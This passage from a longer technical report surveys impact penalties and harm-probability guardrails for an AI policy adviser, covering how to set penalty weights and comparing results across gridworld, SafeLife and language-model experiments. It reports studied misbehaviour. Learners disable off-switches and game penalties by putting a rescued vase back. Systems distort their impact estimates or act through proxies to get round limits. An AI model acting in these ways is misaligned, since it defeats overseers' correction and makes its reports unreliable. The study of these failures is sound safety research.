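The choice of baseline mattered as much as the measure. In one test, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person while the learner walks to a goal. In another, the learner earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. In a third, the learner must move a box without trapping it in a corner.

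| Baseline for relative reachability | Leaves the sushi alone | Keeps the vase safe | Keeps the box out of the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting situation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Never having acted | Yes | No | Yes |
| Not having taken the latest action | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A learner penalised for changes from the starting situation took the sushi away, because eating it is irreversible. When the penalty instead measured differences from what would have happened if the learner had never acted, the learner rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. It did this because the vase would have broken without its help, so the penalty continued for as long as the vase stayed whole. The researchers chose each penalty's weight using a measure of true performance that the learner couldn't see, so these results apply to well-tuned penalties.

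Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline could produce the same behaviour in an adviser. Once the ministry's shortage is over, every month with well-stocked hospitals differs from the world without the adviser. If the penalty on later answers includes that difference, the adviser can improve its score by recommending that the ministry close the line. Ending the episode after each answer doesn't prevent this if the next answer has the same baseline.

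Comparing each answer only with silence on that question removes this incentive, but small effects can then add up. A hundred answers that each divert 1% of the solvent would each have a small R but together use all of it. Silence can also be a bad baseline. Krakovna and colleagues describe a self-driving car on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash, so the car is not penalised for spilling coffee. Similarly, if a hospital depends on an adviser for its dosing schedules, silence would harm patients, and a careless schedule may look harmless by comparison.

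### Keeping other goals attainable

Attainable utility preservation measures side effects using goals instead of situations. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) give the system a set of extra goals and calculate how well it could achieve each one after an action and after doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences divided by the total score after doing nothing. If three goals score 10, 8 and 2 after doing nothing, and 10, 3 and 5 after the action, the penalty is (0 + 5 + 3) ÷ 20 = 0.4.

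The penalty applies to increases in the system's ability to achieve its goals as well as decreases, so that the system doesn't resist correction. Avoiding shutdown can increase that ability, and a penalty on decreases alone wouldn't discourage this.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds. The learner had to avoid trapping a crate, bumping into a person, disabling its own off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone. An ordinary learner failed the first three tests, while the full method passed all five. A version that compared the learner's actions with never having acted put the vase back, and a version that penalised only decreases disabled the off-switch.

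The extra goals were random and unrelated to crates or people, yet as few as five were enough. This suggests that actions that ruin one goal often affect many others. The successful version had a model that predicted the gridworld perfectly several steps ahead, while a version that learned without such a model still disabled the switch.

A harder test used SafeLife, a game in which patterns of living and dead cells evolve by simple rules. Its designers wrote in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) that impact measures needed more research to work in large, changing worlds. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, adapted attainable utility preservation to the game, using a single extra goal that a small network generated after random exploration. The learner earned points for building or removing certain patterns. Side effects were differences between the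 green patterns, which didn't count toward its reward, and how those patterns would have evolved on their own.

| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |

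The penalty reduced side effects in every task, though not always by much, and a heavy enough penalty made the learner stop moving. A simpler penalty on every cell that differed from its starting value protected green patterns better in two of the unchanging worlds. But when new cells appeared at random, the simpler penalty left the learner wandering and usually earning nothing. An adviser's world also changes constantly for reasons unrelated to its advice, so comparing the present with the past would be a poor way to measure the advice's effects.

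### Leaving room for future tasks

Side effects matter partly because people may want something else done afterwards. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) turns this idea into a score. The score assumes that an unknown second task follows the current one, and it gives the system credit for how quickly it could complete that task in the world it has left behind. For example, a plan that uses up the available solvent loses credit for every future task that needs solvent.

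On its own, this credit rewards interference. If a person is about to eat some food, the system can keep future tasks involving that food possible by taking it away. The researchers therefore imagine a second system that did nothing during the first task, and give credit only when both systems have completed the future task. If the idle system would need 10 steps, its credit is 0.99¹⁰, or 0.90. A system that has made the task harder, so that it takes 20 steps, gets 0.82, while one that has made the task easier gets only 0.90. The researchers prove that in a world without chance events, no course of action earns more of this credit than doing nothing. In their gridworld tests, the method avoided both side effects and interference. Penalising irreversible actions failed when the task required one, because further damage after that action did not increase the penalty.

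They also found that comparing each action only with not taking it can leave a system with no incentive to prevent harm that its earlier actions will cause. Suppose a system opens a door to go to a shop, and the wind will break a vase if the door stays open. The system is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, the vase will break by default, so the system gains nothing by closing the door. It does gain by closing the door if the comparison is with what would have happened had it never acted.

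An adviser compared only with silence on each question would have the same problem. It might be penalised for the epilepsy shortage when it recommends the idle line, then have no reason to mention the solvent the following week, when the ministry could still order more. If it were compared with never having been switched on, it would have a reason to give that warning, but also a reason to undo the good it has done. As a compromise, Naiff and Goel suggest comparing the system with doing nothing over a limited period. Undoing a recent effect is often helpful, like closing the door, while undoing an old one can hurt people who have since come to rely on it. For the ministry, the period might run from a recommendation until the line opens.

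### Whose abilities should count

Reachability and attainable utility both measure what the system itself can still do. Naiff and Goel point out that a system can get around a limit on its own power by building another system or persuading a person to act for it. An adviser normally has an effect by persuading people to act. The idle line could make doctors unable to treat epilepsy without changing the adviser's ability to write answers.

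A designer would therefore have to apply these measures to other people's goals. For the ministry, those goals might include keeping each group of patients supplied, replacing a failed supplier and reversing the plan within a month. The random goals that worked in gridworlds may not carry over, because in those tests the system's own movements caused the damage. Naiff and Goel leave open how an oracle or a language model might get round an impact measure. They also warn that a system which calculates R from its own model of the world has an incentive to distort that model to make its plans look harmless.

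One proposal is to train a separate classifier on people's ratings of impact. People may agree more about how large a change is than about whether it is good. A finance official and a patients' group could both call closing a hospital a large change while disagreeing about whether to do it. A cautious designer could use the highest rating anyone gives, though with many raters this would block a lot of useful advice.

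### Recent tests with language models

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to language models by replacing the extra goals with overseers. Each overseer scores the proposed option and a cautious default, and the penalty is the sum of the differences. If one overseer gives the default 9 and the proposed option 4, and another gives both 8, the penalty is 5. The penalty's weight rises after a violation and falls otherwise, so violations settle near a chosen rate.

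In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played a text adventure in which some choices involved harm, deception or theft. Five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each checked for a different kind of wrongdoing. The default was the choice with the fewest violations.

| Setting | Violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
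| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The loosest target removed about two-fifths of the violations without reducing the reward, but stricter targets reduced it. Each setting had ten runs of 100 steps, and rewards varied considerably between runs. Another call to Sonnet identified the violations, so the experiment doesn't show how often Sonnet missed one that a person would have noticed. In a separate coding experiment, weaker overseers also kept a stronger agent's planted security flaws close to a chosen rate, though the agent solved fewer problems. Overman and Bayati say the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

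This penalty would be easy to try on written advice, because overseers can score a text without simulating the world. The ministry could compare each answer with a default of "no recommendation" and appoint one overseer to consider other patients. But if no overseer knew about the solvent, the penalty would not count the idle line. It would also penalise an answer for being much better liked by the overseers than the default.

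Other recent work is about agents' actions. *POLAR* (2026) scores whether an agent can undo or compensate for a step it takes with software, and *Can You Undo It?* (2026) classifies actions by how reversible they are. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) contains 365 tasks that test whether agents damage correct work after a false accusation. In one case, an agent caused an outage by removing the settings for a working security certificate, although it had recognised that this would disable secure connections.

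*Under the Influence* (2026) comes closest to measuring the effects of advice. It compares how well AI agents perform tasks with and without an adviser, which may be helpful or malicious. Malicious advice lowered Claude Opus 4.8's performance by 75% from its baseline in web navigation but by only 10% in merging code, so an adviser's effect can depend heavily on the task. But the advice went to AI agents rather than people, and the study measured task success, which wouldn't reveal side effects such as a shortage elsewhere.

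None of these experiments tests an impact penalty on advice that people act on. The ministry could collect some of the missing evidence from erasure events, which hide answers at random. Comparing what happens after hidden answers with what happens after answers that officials read would show the average effect of the advice, including on medicines nobody asked about. With 73 hidden answers a year, the ministry could detect an average change of about a quarter of a standard deviation in, say, shortages of other drugs, but it could not detect the effect of a single disastrous answer this way.

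## Setting the weight of the side-effect penalty

Once a designer has chosen a way to measure R, the weight μ determines how much change the system will accept for a better task score. If μ is 0.1, an answer must raise the task score by more than 0.1 for each unit of R to score higher than giving no answer.

Armstrong and Levinstein describe starting with a penalty weight μ so large that the system stays silent, then lowering it until the system gives useful advice. They raise two objections. Nobody knows how quickly to lower μ, so a million small reductions might change nothing and the next might move μ past the safe range into the dangerous one. There may also be no safe range, because even the news that an AI system has done something could have a large impact.

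### A range that shrinks and disappears

Suppose the ministry's adviser can stay silent, suggest buying from two foreign suppliers, or suggest that the government take over every drug factory in the country. The task score u runs from 0 to 1, and the units of R are invented.

| Answer | u | R |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 0 |
| Modest advice (foreign suppliers) | 0.6 | 2 |
| Sweeping advice (take over the factories) | 1 | 10 |

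Modest advice scores higher than silence when 0.6 − 2μ > 0, or μ < 0.3. It scores higher than sweeping advice when 0.6 − 2μ > 1 − 10μ, or μ > 0.05. The system therefore gives modest advice for any μ between 0.05 and 0.3. This range depends heavily on the impact of the modest advice.

| R of the modest advice | Beats silence if μ is below | Beats sweeping advice if μ is above | Safe range |
|---|---|---|---|
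| 2 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.08 to 0.12 |
| 7 | 0.086 | 0.133 | None |

In the second row, a designer who halves μ from 0.15 to 0.075 skips the safe range. At 0.15 both kinds of advice score below zero, so the system is silent. At 0.075 the modest advice scores 0.225 and the sweeping advice 0.25, so the system gives the sweeping advice. In the third row, even the smallest steps don't help, because the system is silent at any μ above 0.1 and gives the sweeping advice at any μ below it.

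To see when a safe range exists, let the modest advice have a task score of u₁ and an impact of R₁, and let the sweeping advice have the larger values u₂ and R₂. The modest advice wins if

(u₂ − u₁)/(R₂ − R₁) < μ < u₁/R₁.

Some μ satisfies this only if the left-hand side is smaller than the right-hand side. Multiplying both by R₁(R₂ − R₁) and cancelling the term they share gives u₂R₁ < u₁R₂, or

u₁/R₁ > u₂/R₂.

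The modest advice must have a higher ratio of task score to impact than the sweeping advice. The ratio is 0.1 for the sweeping advice and 0.3, 0.12 or 0.086 for the modest advice, depending on the row.

This condition also shows how publicity could eliminate the safe range. Suppose newspapers report every answer, and this adds 10 to R whatever the answer says. The modest advice then has an R of 12 and the sweeping advice an R of 20, and both earn 0.05 per unit of R. If publicity adds more than 10, no value of μ leads the AI to choose the modest advice.

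### A limit on impact instead of a price

A designer can instead set a hard cap, so that the system picks the answer with the highest u among those with an R of at most 8. The cap excludes the sweeping advice, so the system picks the modest advice even when its R is 7. A cap works whenever the modest advice has the smaller impact, regardless of how much u each answer provides per unit of R. Officials may also find it easier to say how much change is too much than how much change an extra tenth of a point is worth.

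Naiff and Goel compare the choice to an investor's trade-off between risk and return. They suggest that a system should avoid any action off the "efficient frontier", meaning one for which some alternative offers more value with the same or less impact. The modest advice with an R of 7 is on that frontier, since no other answer offers as much value with so little impact, but the system won't choose it at any value of μ. A penalty with a fixed weight can therefore exclude answers that a sensible official would choose.

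The cap does not penalize impact below it, so a plan with a u of 0.61 and an R of 7.9 would beat the modest advice, which has a u of 0.6 and an R of 2. Adding a small penalty corrects this. With a μ of 0.01, the modest advice scores 0.58 and the other plan 0.53.

A cap also makes errors near the limit more serious. If the system underestimates the sweeping advice's R as 7.9, the cap allows it. A μ of 0.15 would still reject it, because 1 − 0.15 × 7.9 is below zero. It would also still allow the modest advice, which has an R of 2. A designer who can include both a cap and a weighted penalty should probably do so.

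### A weight that is certainly high enough

The designer can work out a safe lower limit for μ without knowing what modest advice is available. Suppose u never exceeds 1 and every unacceptable outcome has an R of at least 10. An answer that leads to such an outcome scores at most 1 − 10μ, which is below zero for any μ above 0.1. Silence scores zero, so with μ above 0.1 the system ranks silence above all of these answers.

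Overman and Bayati prove the general version. Let B be the largest amount by which any option's task score can exceed the default's, and let κ be the smallest penalty on any harmful option. If the weight μ is at least B/κ, the system never chooses a harmful option, provided that the default is harmless and wins any tie. They also cover harms of different sizes. Suppose harm is measured from 0 to 1 and R is always at least ten times the harm. A μ of 0.2 then rules out every harm of 0.5 or more. Ruling out every harm of 0.1 or more takes a μ of 1, which would also rule out the modest advice.

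The threshold is sufficient but not always necessary. When the modest advice has an R of 2, a μ of 0.06 also works. The threshold may also rule out all useful advice. For example, if the modest advice has an R of 7, it scores −0.1 at a μ of 0.1.

A μ of 0.1 doesn't rule out gambles, either. If R is an average over possible outcomes, an answer with a 1% chance of an unacceptable outcome may have an R of only 0.1, which lowers its score by just 0.01. μ might have to be as high as 10 to make silence score higher than this gamble, and the modest advice would then score −19.4. A limit on the probability of harm, applied before an answer is released, deals with such gambles with a much smaller loss of useful advice.

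Errors in estimating R raise the threshold. If the estimate can be wrong by up to *e* units either way, an unacceptable outcome might have an estimated R of only 10 − *e*, so μ must be above 1/(10 − *e*). The modest advice might have an estimated R of 2 + *e*, so the ministry can count on receiving it only if μ is below 0.6/(2 + *e*).

| Largest error in R | μ needed to rule out sweeping advice | μ below which modest advice is assured |
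|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

The two limits meet at an error of 2.5. Beyond that, the designer can no longer be sure of getting modest advice and avoiding sweeping advice with the same μ.

The designer needs the largest error, not a typical one, because a system that looks for the highest total score tends to find answers whose R is too low. In Overman and Bayati's method, errors also count twice, because the penalty compares the overseers' scores for an option with their scores for the default. If their errors can add up to 2 for each of these, a penalty of 10 may appear as 6, and the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.17. No weight protects against a harm that the system can't foresee.

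### Lowering μ in practice

These results suggest a safer version of the obvious procedure.

1. Fix the scales. Limit u to the range from 0 to 1, write down the units of R, and leave both alone afterwards. Turner and colleagues show that if a designer multiplies the task reward by some factor, the best behaviour stays the same only if the weight grows by that factor too.
2. Look for unacceptable outcomes with a low R. Ask people to invent harmful answers that the measure would barely penalise, take the lowest R they find, and subtract the largest plausible error. With 10 and 2, this leaves 8 and a threshold of 0.125.
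3. Add a margin for outcomes that nobody thought of. A margin of one half raises the threshold to about 0.19. This is the floor, and the search never goes below it.
4. Start with a μ at which the system is silent on every test question, such as 10, and cut it by 10% at a time.
5. At each step, ask the same questions again. Reviewers read the answers in a setting where nobody can act on them, and record u, R and the share of silences.
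6. Stop at the first μ that gives useful enough advice, or at the floor.

In the example with an R of 2, the system first gives the modest advice after 34 cuts, at a μ of 0.28. If it still gave no advice after 37 cuts, μ would be 0.20 and the search would end, since another cut would take μ below the floor. The ministry should then ask a narrower question, use a cap, or find a version of R that doesn't count the effects the ministry wants.

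The size of each cut to μ determines which ranges the search can miss. Cutting μ by 10% each time can't skip a range whose top is more than about 1.11 times its bottom, while halving it can skip any range whose top is less than twice its bottom. Subtracting a fixed amount works badly, because a step of 0.1 hardly matters when μ is 10 but takes μ from 0.15 to 0.05. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), a review of such penalties, warns that tuning with fixed steps might always jump from inaction to unsafe behaviour.

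Several signs should make the designer stop and go back to the last silent setting:

- The average R of the answers leaps between neighbouring values of μ, for instance from 0 to 10. The search has either missed the safe range or shown that there isn't one.
- Reviewers call an answer a large change although its R is low. The measure is wrong, so the floor is too.
- Two systems trained with the same μ behave very differently, which suggests that the setting is close to a boundary.

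Naiff and Goel doubt that reviewers can reliably tell when μ has left the safe range. The procedure relies on a smooth transition from "safe and ineffective" to "harmful and effective", with a usable middle. If the transition isn't smooth, the middle will be hard to find and may be unstable. A capable system may foresee long-term effects that its reviewers don't, so the reviewers could approve a setting that is already unsafe. Naiff and Goel conclude that using the penalty well is an open problem even when the impact measure is correct.

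This objection is strongest against a search that relies only on reviewers to decide when to stop. A floor calculated beforehand doesn't depend on how they read each answer, but it requires someone to have found the unacceptable outcome with the lowest R, which is hard for the same reason.

### What published sweeps found

Researchers have tried many weights in simulations, though mostly for systems that act. The values differ enormously, partly because the weight also has to convert units of impact into units of reward, as *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers* points out.

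Turner and colleagues used a weight of 0.67 in their gridworlds. Side effects returned in the crate test when the weight was small, and the learner never ended a test by reaching the goal when the weight was above 1. Reaching the goal earned 1 point but ended the episode, which reduced the learner's score on every extra goal to zero. That made the scaled penalty 1 before weighting, so the net reward for finishing was 1 minus the weight, which is negative for any weight above 1.

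Two weaker versions of the method left the off-switch alone only when the weight was above 1, so no single weight let them both leave the switch alone and reach the goal in the other tests. The full method passed both kinds of test at a weight of 0.67 because it measured impact better, comparing the effects of its actions several steps ahead.

In the game SafeLife, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) raised the penalty's weight from 0.001 to 0.1 during training. The cautious procedure lowers the weight instead. Raising it lets the learner master the task first, since a learner that faces too heavy a penalty chooses to do nothing. This order is harmless in a game, but an adviser trained this way should have no real readers until the weight reaches its final value.

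Changing how long an episode lasts can make an old weight useless. In the gridworlds of *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022), reaching the goal no longer ended the episode, so the learner could keep collecting reward without incurring a larger penalty. The experimenters compensated by multiplying the reward by 0.004. With their weight of 0.01, this is equivalent to using a weight of 2.5 with the original reward. The ministry would face the same problem if it switched from scoring answers the same afternoon to adding up results until March.

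Two recent sweeps penalised something other than impact, but they show how the range of workable weights varies in width and scale. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight weights from 0.3 to 1,000 on the cost of breaking safety rules. The highest weight that kept average reward above 75% of its unpenalised level was 1 in a small grid task, 10 in two simulated robot tasks and 30 in two others. Each weight was about three times the one before, so steps of this size could easily miss a range as narrow as 0.08 to 0.12.

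*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) penalised rewards that the learner was unsure about. With weights below 2, the learner sometimes went back to exploiting a flawed reward. A weight of 5 worked well, and weights above 10 could make the learner explore too little. If those limits are right, the highest usable weight is at most five times the lowest, and a search that changes the weight by 10% at a time would easily find that range.

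### Letting software find the weight

Constrained optimisation reverses the designer's choice. The designer sets a limit on the average cost, and the software adjusts the weight during training until the system respects it. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for a software library, gives the usual rule:

new weight = old weight + step × (average cost − limit), but never below zero.

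If the limit is 3, the average R is 5 and the step is 0.01, the weight rises by 0.02. If the average R then drops to 2, the weight falls by 0.01. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the weight as a learned penalty for violating the limit.

The limit has to apply to each answer separately, because a limit on the average can lead the system to give the ministry the wrong kind of advice. Suppose the modest advice has an R of 7 and the ministry sets the limit at 7. No weight makes the system choose the modest advice, so the rule moves μ up and down around 0.1. The system gives the sweeping advice 70% of the time and is silent the rest of the time. Its average R is 7 and its average u is 0.7, compared with 0.6 for the modest advice. The mixture therefore solves the designer's stated problem better than the modest advice does, even though seven in ten answers are unacceptable.

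*Saute RL* (2022) tests a method that aims to keep nearly every run within the limit, not just the average. The table shows its results on Car Goal, a simulated driving task.

| Method | Task score | Average safety cost | Cost exceeded in 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 2.96 | 19.9 | 68 |
| Automatically adjusted weight | 2.91 | 13.7 | 83 |
| Sauté | 2.81 | 0.2 | 0 |

The adjusted weight lowered the average cost by about a third, but its worst runs were no better than those of the unrestrained learner. Sauté almost eliminated the cost and gave up about 5% of the task score. Sauté's designers ran the comparison, and it covers only one task, but it illustrates that the average cost can fall without any improvement in the worst runs.

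Automatic weights are also hard to keep steady. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that the system breaks the limit if the weight reacts too slowly. OmniSafe warns that a large starting weight or step may leave the system with little reward, so the designer must still choose both. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the choice of weight is crucial to how well such methods work.

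*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reduced the swings with a method from control engineering. The usual rule adjusts the weight using only the accumulated excess over the limit, while the new rule also responds to the present excess and its rate of change. The Sauté paper used this version for the adjusted weight in the table and found no significant advantage over the usual rule, despite careful tuning.

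*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that both kinds of rule still oscillate and often break the limit. The paper's controller reduced violations by up to 74%. Violations during training do no harm in a simulator, but they would matter if the ministry adjusted μ while officials were acting on the answers.

Overman and Bayati's method adjusts the weight in this way while the system is in use. After each answer, it adds a small step multiplied by (loss − target), where the loss is 1 if the answer was harmful and 0 otherwise. If the true threshold is 0.1, the weight starts at zero, the step is 0.01 and the target is 5%, each harmful answer raises the weight by 0.0095. In the worst case, the system gives 11 harmful answers in a row before the weight passes 0.1. Starting the weight at the threshold avoids this run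 of harmful answers.

Each harmless answer lowers the weight by 0.0005, so 19 of them cancel the increase from one harmful answer. The weight keeps falling until an answer does harm, and the method can settle at one harmful answer in 20, or ten a day for a ministry that asks 200 questions a day. In the text adventure, the weight peaked at an average of 0.82 for a target of 5% and 0.49 for a target of 15%.

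The method also requires harms to be reported quickly. If harms take three months to appear, 18,000 answers will be waiting for feedback at any time. Overman and Bayati's bound then allows a violation rate about 25 percentage points above the target after a year. When feedback is quick, the method handles change well. In a coding test, violations stayed at about 6%, against a target of 5%, when the share of tasks with a planted flaw jumped from 20% to 80%. For the ministry, the method seems better suited to minor faults that reviewers notice the same day, such as a missing cost estimate, than to shortages of other drugs.

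### From simulations to advice, and from weak systems to strong ones

The arithmetic of the safe range carries over from these experiments to advice, and so does testing many weights instead of guessing one. The weights themselves aren't sensible starting values, because each depends on its own experiment's scales for reward and cost. The experimenters could see every side effect they had defined and start again after each failure. A ministry can't repeat a winter, but it could test weights on past shortages whose outcomes are known, though this would reveal only the side effects that somebody recorded at the time.

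A weight that works for a weak adviser may fail for a stronger one. Suppose the weak adviser can't devise the sweeping plan. It chooses only between silence and the modest advice, so every μ below 0.3 looks safe, and the ministry settles on 0.04. A stronger adviser that thinks of the sweeping plan will choose it, because at this setting the plan scores 0.6 and the modest advice scores 0.52. Tests on a weak system can show the μ at which it starts to give advice, but they can't show the μ below which a stronger system becomes dangerous.

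A floor of 0.1 would have prevented this failure, as long as every unacceptable outcome still had an R of at least 10. But a stronger system searches more widely and may find an unacceptable answer with a u of 1 and an R of 3. Ruling that out requires a μ above 0.33, but the modest advice is already lost at 0.3. Naiff and Goel describe how an unacceptable outcome could get a low R when the measure is based on what the system can still achieve. A powerful enough system has so many options that it can change the world a great deal and still keep all its goals within reach.

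Better prediction can cause the opposite failure. R counts only differences the system can foresee, and Armstrong and Levinstein note that a system's limitations make its estimated impact smaller. A stronger system may foresee more consequences of the same purchase from foreign suppliers, raising R from 2 to 7. This eliminates the safe range, even though the advice and its real effects have not changed.

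A system that can distort its estimates of R can also change the penalty while μ stays fixed. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that a system committed to low impact would arguably preserve that commitment in its later versions, but they don't find this argument fully reassuring. They recommend defining the estimates abstractly, because a definition such as "the output of that box over there" fails once somebody modifies the box.

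The ministry should therefore repeat the whole procedure for each new version of its adviser, including the search for harmful answers with a low R. The old results remain useful for comparison. If the previous version first gave advice at a μ of 0.28 and the new one first gives it at 0.9, or still gives none at 0.2, then either the adviser's estimates of R or the plans it can devise have changed. Reviewers should find out which before anyone acts on the new version's advice.

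## Withholding answers that are too likely to cause harm

An impact penalty is a poor defence against answers with a small chance of disaster, so a separate guardrail checks for them. Before anyone reads an answer, the guardrail estimates the probability that giving it will lead to a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the estimate is above a threshold τ.

Suppose the ministry's adviser proposes a new recipe for the antibiotic, and the specified harm is that an impurity in the drug kills more than ten patients. If τ is one in 10,000, the guardrail releases the recipe when it estimates the probability of that harm at one in 50,000 and withholds it when the estimate is one in 2,000.

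### Two ways to choose τ

One way to set the threshold τ is to compare the benefit of an answer with the loss from the harm. Suppose a useful answer is worth 1 unit to the ministry and the harm would be a loss of a million units. If the answer causes the harm with probability p, releasing it has an expected value of 1 − 1,000,000p, and withholding it has a value of zero. Releasing it is better only when p is below one in a million, which is therefore the value of τ. In general, τ is the benefit divided by the loss.

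An answer's benefit is how much better off the ministry is with it than without it. A pharmacist can convert a dose in a minute, so an adviser's conversion may be worth a thousandth as much as a plan that ends the shortage. The threshold τ for the conversion should then be a thousand times lower, although most conversions are safe enough to pass anyway.

The other calculation starts from the number of answers. An adviser that gives a million answers a day with a τ of one in 10,000 could cause up to

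1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100 expected harms a day.

This is a maximum, since most answers will be well below the threshold. To guarantee at most one expected harm a year, τ would have to be about one in 365 million. The ministry asks only 73,000 questions a year, so it gets the same guarantee with a τ of one in 73,000.

The two calculations can give different values of τ. At a million answers a day, a τ of one in a million allows up to one disaster a day. This breaks even under the first calculation because the answers also bring a million units of benefit. Few governments would accept that. They would either assign a greater loss to each disaster or refuse so many disasters whatever the benefit. A designer should do both calculations and use the lower τ.

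### An average that hides a disagreement

The probability of harm depends on which theory of the world is correct, which nobody knows for certain. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this problem to a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates, the majority may outweigh a correct warning. If it always uses the highest estimate, it never underestimates the risk, but the member with the most far-fetched theory can block anything. The paper proposes weighting each theory by how plausible it is given the evidence, then using the highest estimate among the plausible theories.

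Suppose there are three theories about the impurity in the new recipe.

| Theory | Weight | Probability of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The impurity is harmless | 0.90 | 1 in a million |
| It causes rare allergic reactions | 0.09 | 1 in 1,000 |
| It damages the liver | 0.01 | 0.2 |

The average is 0.90 × 0.000001 + 0.09 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.2, or about 0.002. Nearly all of it comes from the liver theory. With a τ of 0.01, the decision depends on how the guardrail combines the theories.

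| Estimate used | Value | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.002 | Release |
| Highest of the three | 0.2 | Withhold |
| Highest, leaving out the least likely theory | 0.001 | Release |

Leaving out the liver theory makes the worst-case estimate half the average, so taking the worst case over "plausible" theories can be less cautious than simple averaging.

The average also hides how the harms would be distributed. If the ministry released 1,000 recipes with this impurity, the average would imply about two harms. But the same theory would be true for all of them, so there is a 99% chance that the expected number is one or fewer and a 1% chance that it is 200.

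With a τ of one in a million, the guardrail would withhold the recipe under all three rules. The average would pass only if the weight of the liver theory were below five in a million, so the ministry would need enough toxicology data to practically rule out liver damage.

### What the theorems guarantee

Bengio and colleagues prove one result for independent data, in which each observation comes separately from the same fixed process, like tests on randomly chosen batches. The guardrail multiplies each theory's weight by its probability of harm, then uses the probability of harm from the theory with the largest product. Here the products are 0.0000009, 0.00009 and 0.002. The largest belongs to the liver theory, so the guardrail uses that theory's 0.2 and withholds the recipe.

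After enough data, this estimate is never below the true probability, because the true theory eventually has more weight than any other. Another theory can then have a larger product only by predicting more harm. The theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed.

An adviser's data are rarely independent, because last winter's advice affects this winter's shortages. For dependent data, the guardrail goes through the theories from most to least likely. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all the likelier ones, and then uses the highest probability of harm among the theories it has kept. If

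α < δ × the true theory's initial weight,

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is never below the truth on any question at any time. The cautious imitator of a pharmacist relied on the same kind of cut-off.

Suppose the three theories started with equal weights of one third. For 99% assurance, α must be below 0.01 × 1/3, or about 0.0033. The liver theory's weight of 0.01 is above that, so the guardrail keeps the theory and withholds the recipe. The guardrail would drop the theory only if α were above 0.01, and the theorem would then give less than 97% assurance.

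A simpler bound for dependent data is the largest product divided by δ times the true theory's initial weight. In this example, it is 0.002 ÷ 0.0033 ≈ 0.6. If the true theory had started with a weight of one in 1,000, the bound would be 200, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

All these results require the true theory to be on the list with some initial weight. If nobody thought to include a theory involving liver damage, no way of combining the other theories will reveal it. A theory covering everything an adviser might discuss would also be enormous, and the true one might start with a weight far below one in a billion. The guardrail would then need a tiny α and would keep many strange theories, some of which predict disaster from almost any answer.

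### A slot machine that explodes

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Ten yes-or-no features describe each lever, and ten hidden yes-or-no values determine which features pay, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible theories. Each pull pays the lever's average plus random noise. If a payout exceeds a certain limit, the machine explodes and the game ends. The most profitable levers are therefore the most dangerous, much as a company's profits can conflict with safety.

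A game lasts up to 25 pulls. The guardrail blocks any lever whose estimated chance of an explosion is above the threshold, and the game ends if it blocks all ten. The results cover 10,000 games.

| Guardrail | Explosions | Winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the true theory | Almost none at low thresholds, many at 0.1 | Generally higher than with averaging |
| Averages the theories | None at low thresholds, frequent at higher ones | Generally lower than with the true theory |
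| Rule for dependent data, α near 0 | Few | Low, because it blocks almost every lever |
| Rule for dependent data, α near 1 | Frequent | Higher, until explosions end too many games early |
| Rule for independent data | Few | Low |

Even a guardrail that used the true probability of harm failed at a threshold of 0.1. If each of 25 pulls has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 93%. With a threshold of 0.01, it could still be 22%. The designer therefore needs to know how many pulls there will be before choosing a threshold, and the ministry likewise needs to know how many questions it will ask.

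With moderate values of α, the rule for dependent data did about as well as averaging, sometimes with more explosions and sometimes with fewer. More worryingly, with a high α it usually underestimated the risk of levers that had a 50% chance of exploding. It overestimated risk more often than the theorem requires, but mostly for safer levers. Guardrail tests should therefore check the estimates for dangerous answers separately.

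This game is about the easiest version of the problem, because a computer can calculate the weight of all 1,024 theories and one of them is exactly right.

### Comparing an answer with silence

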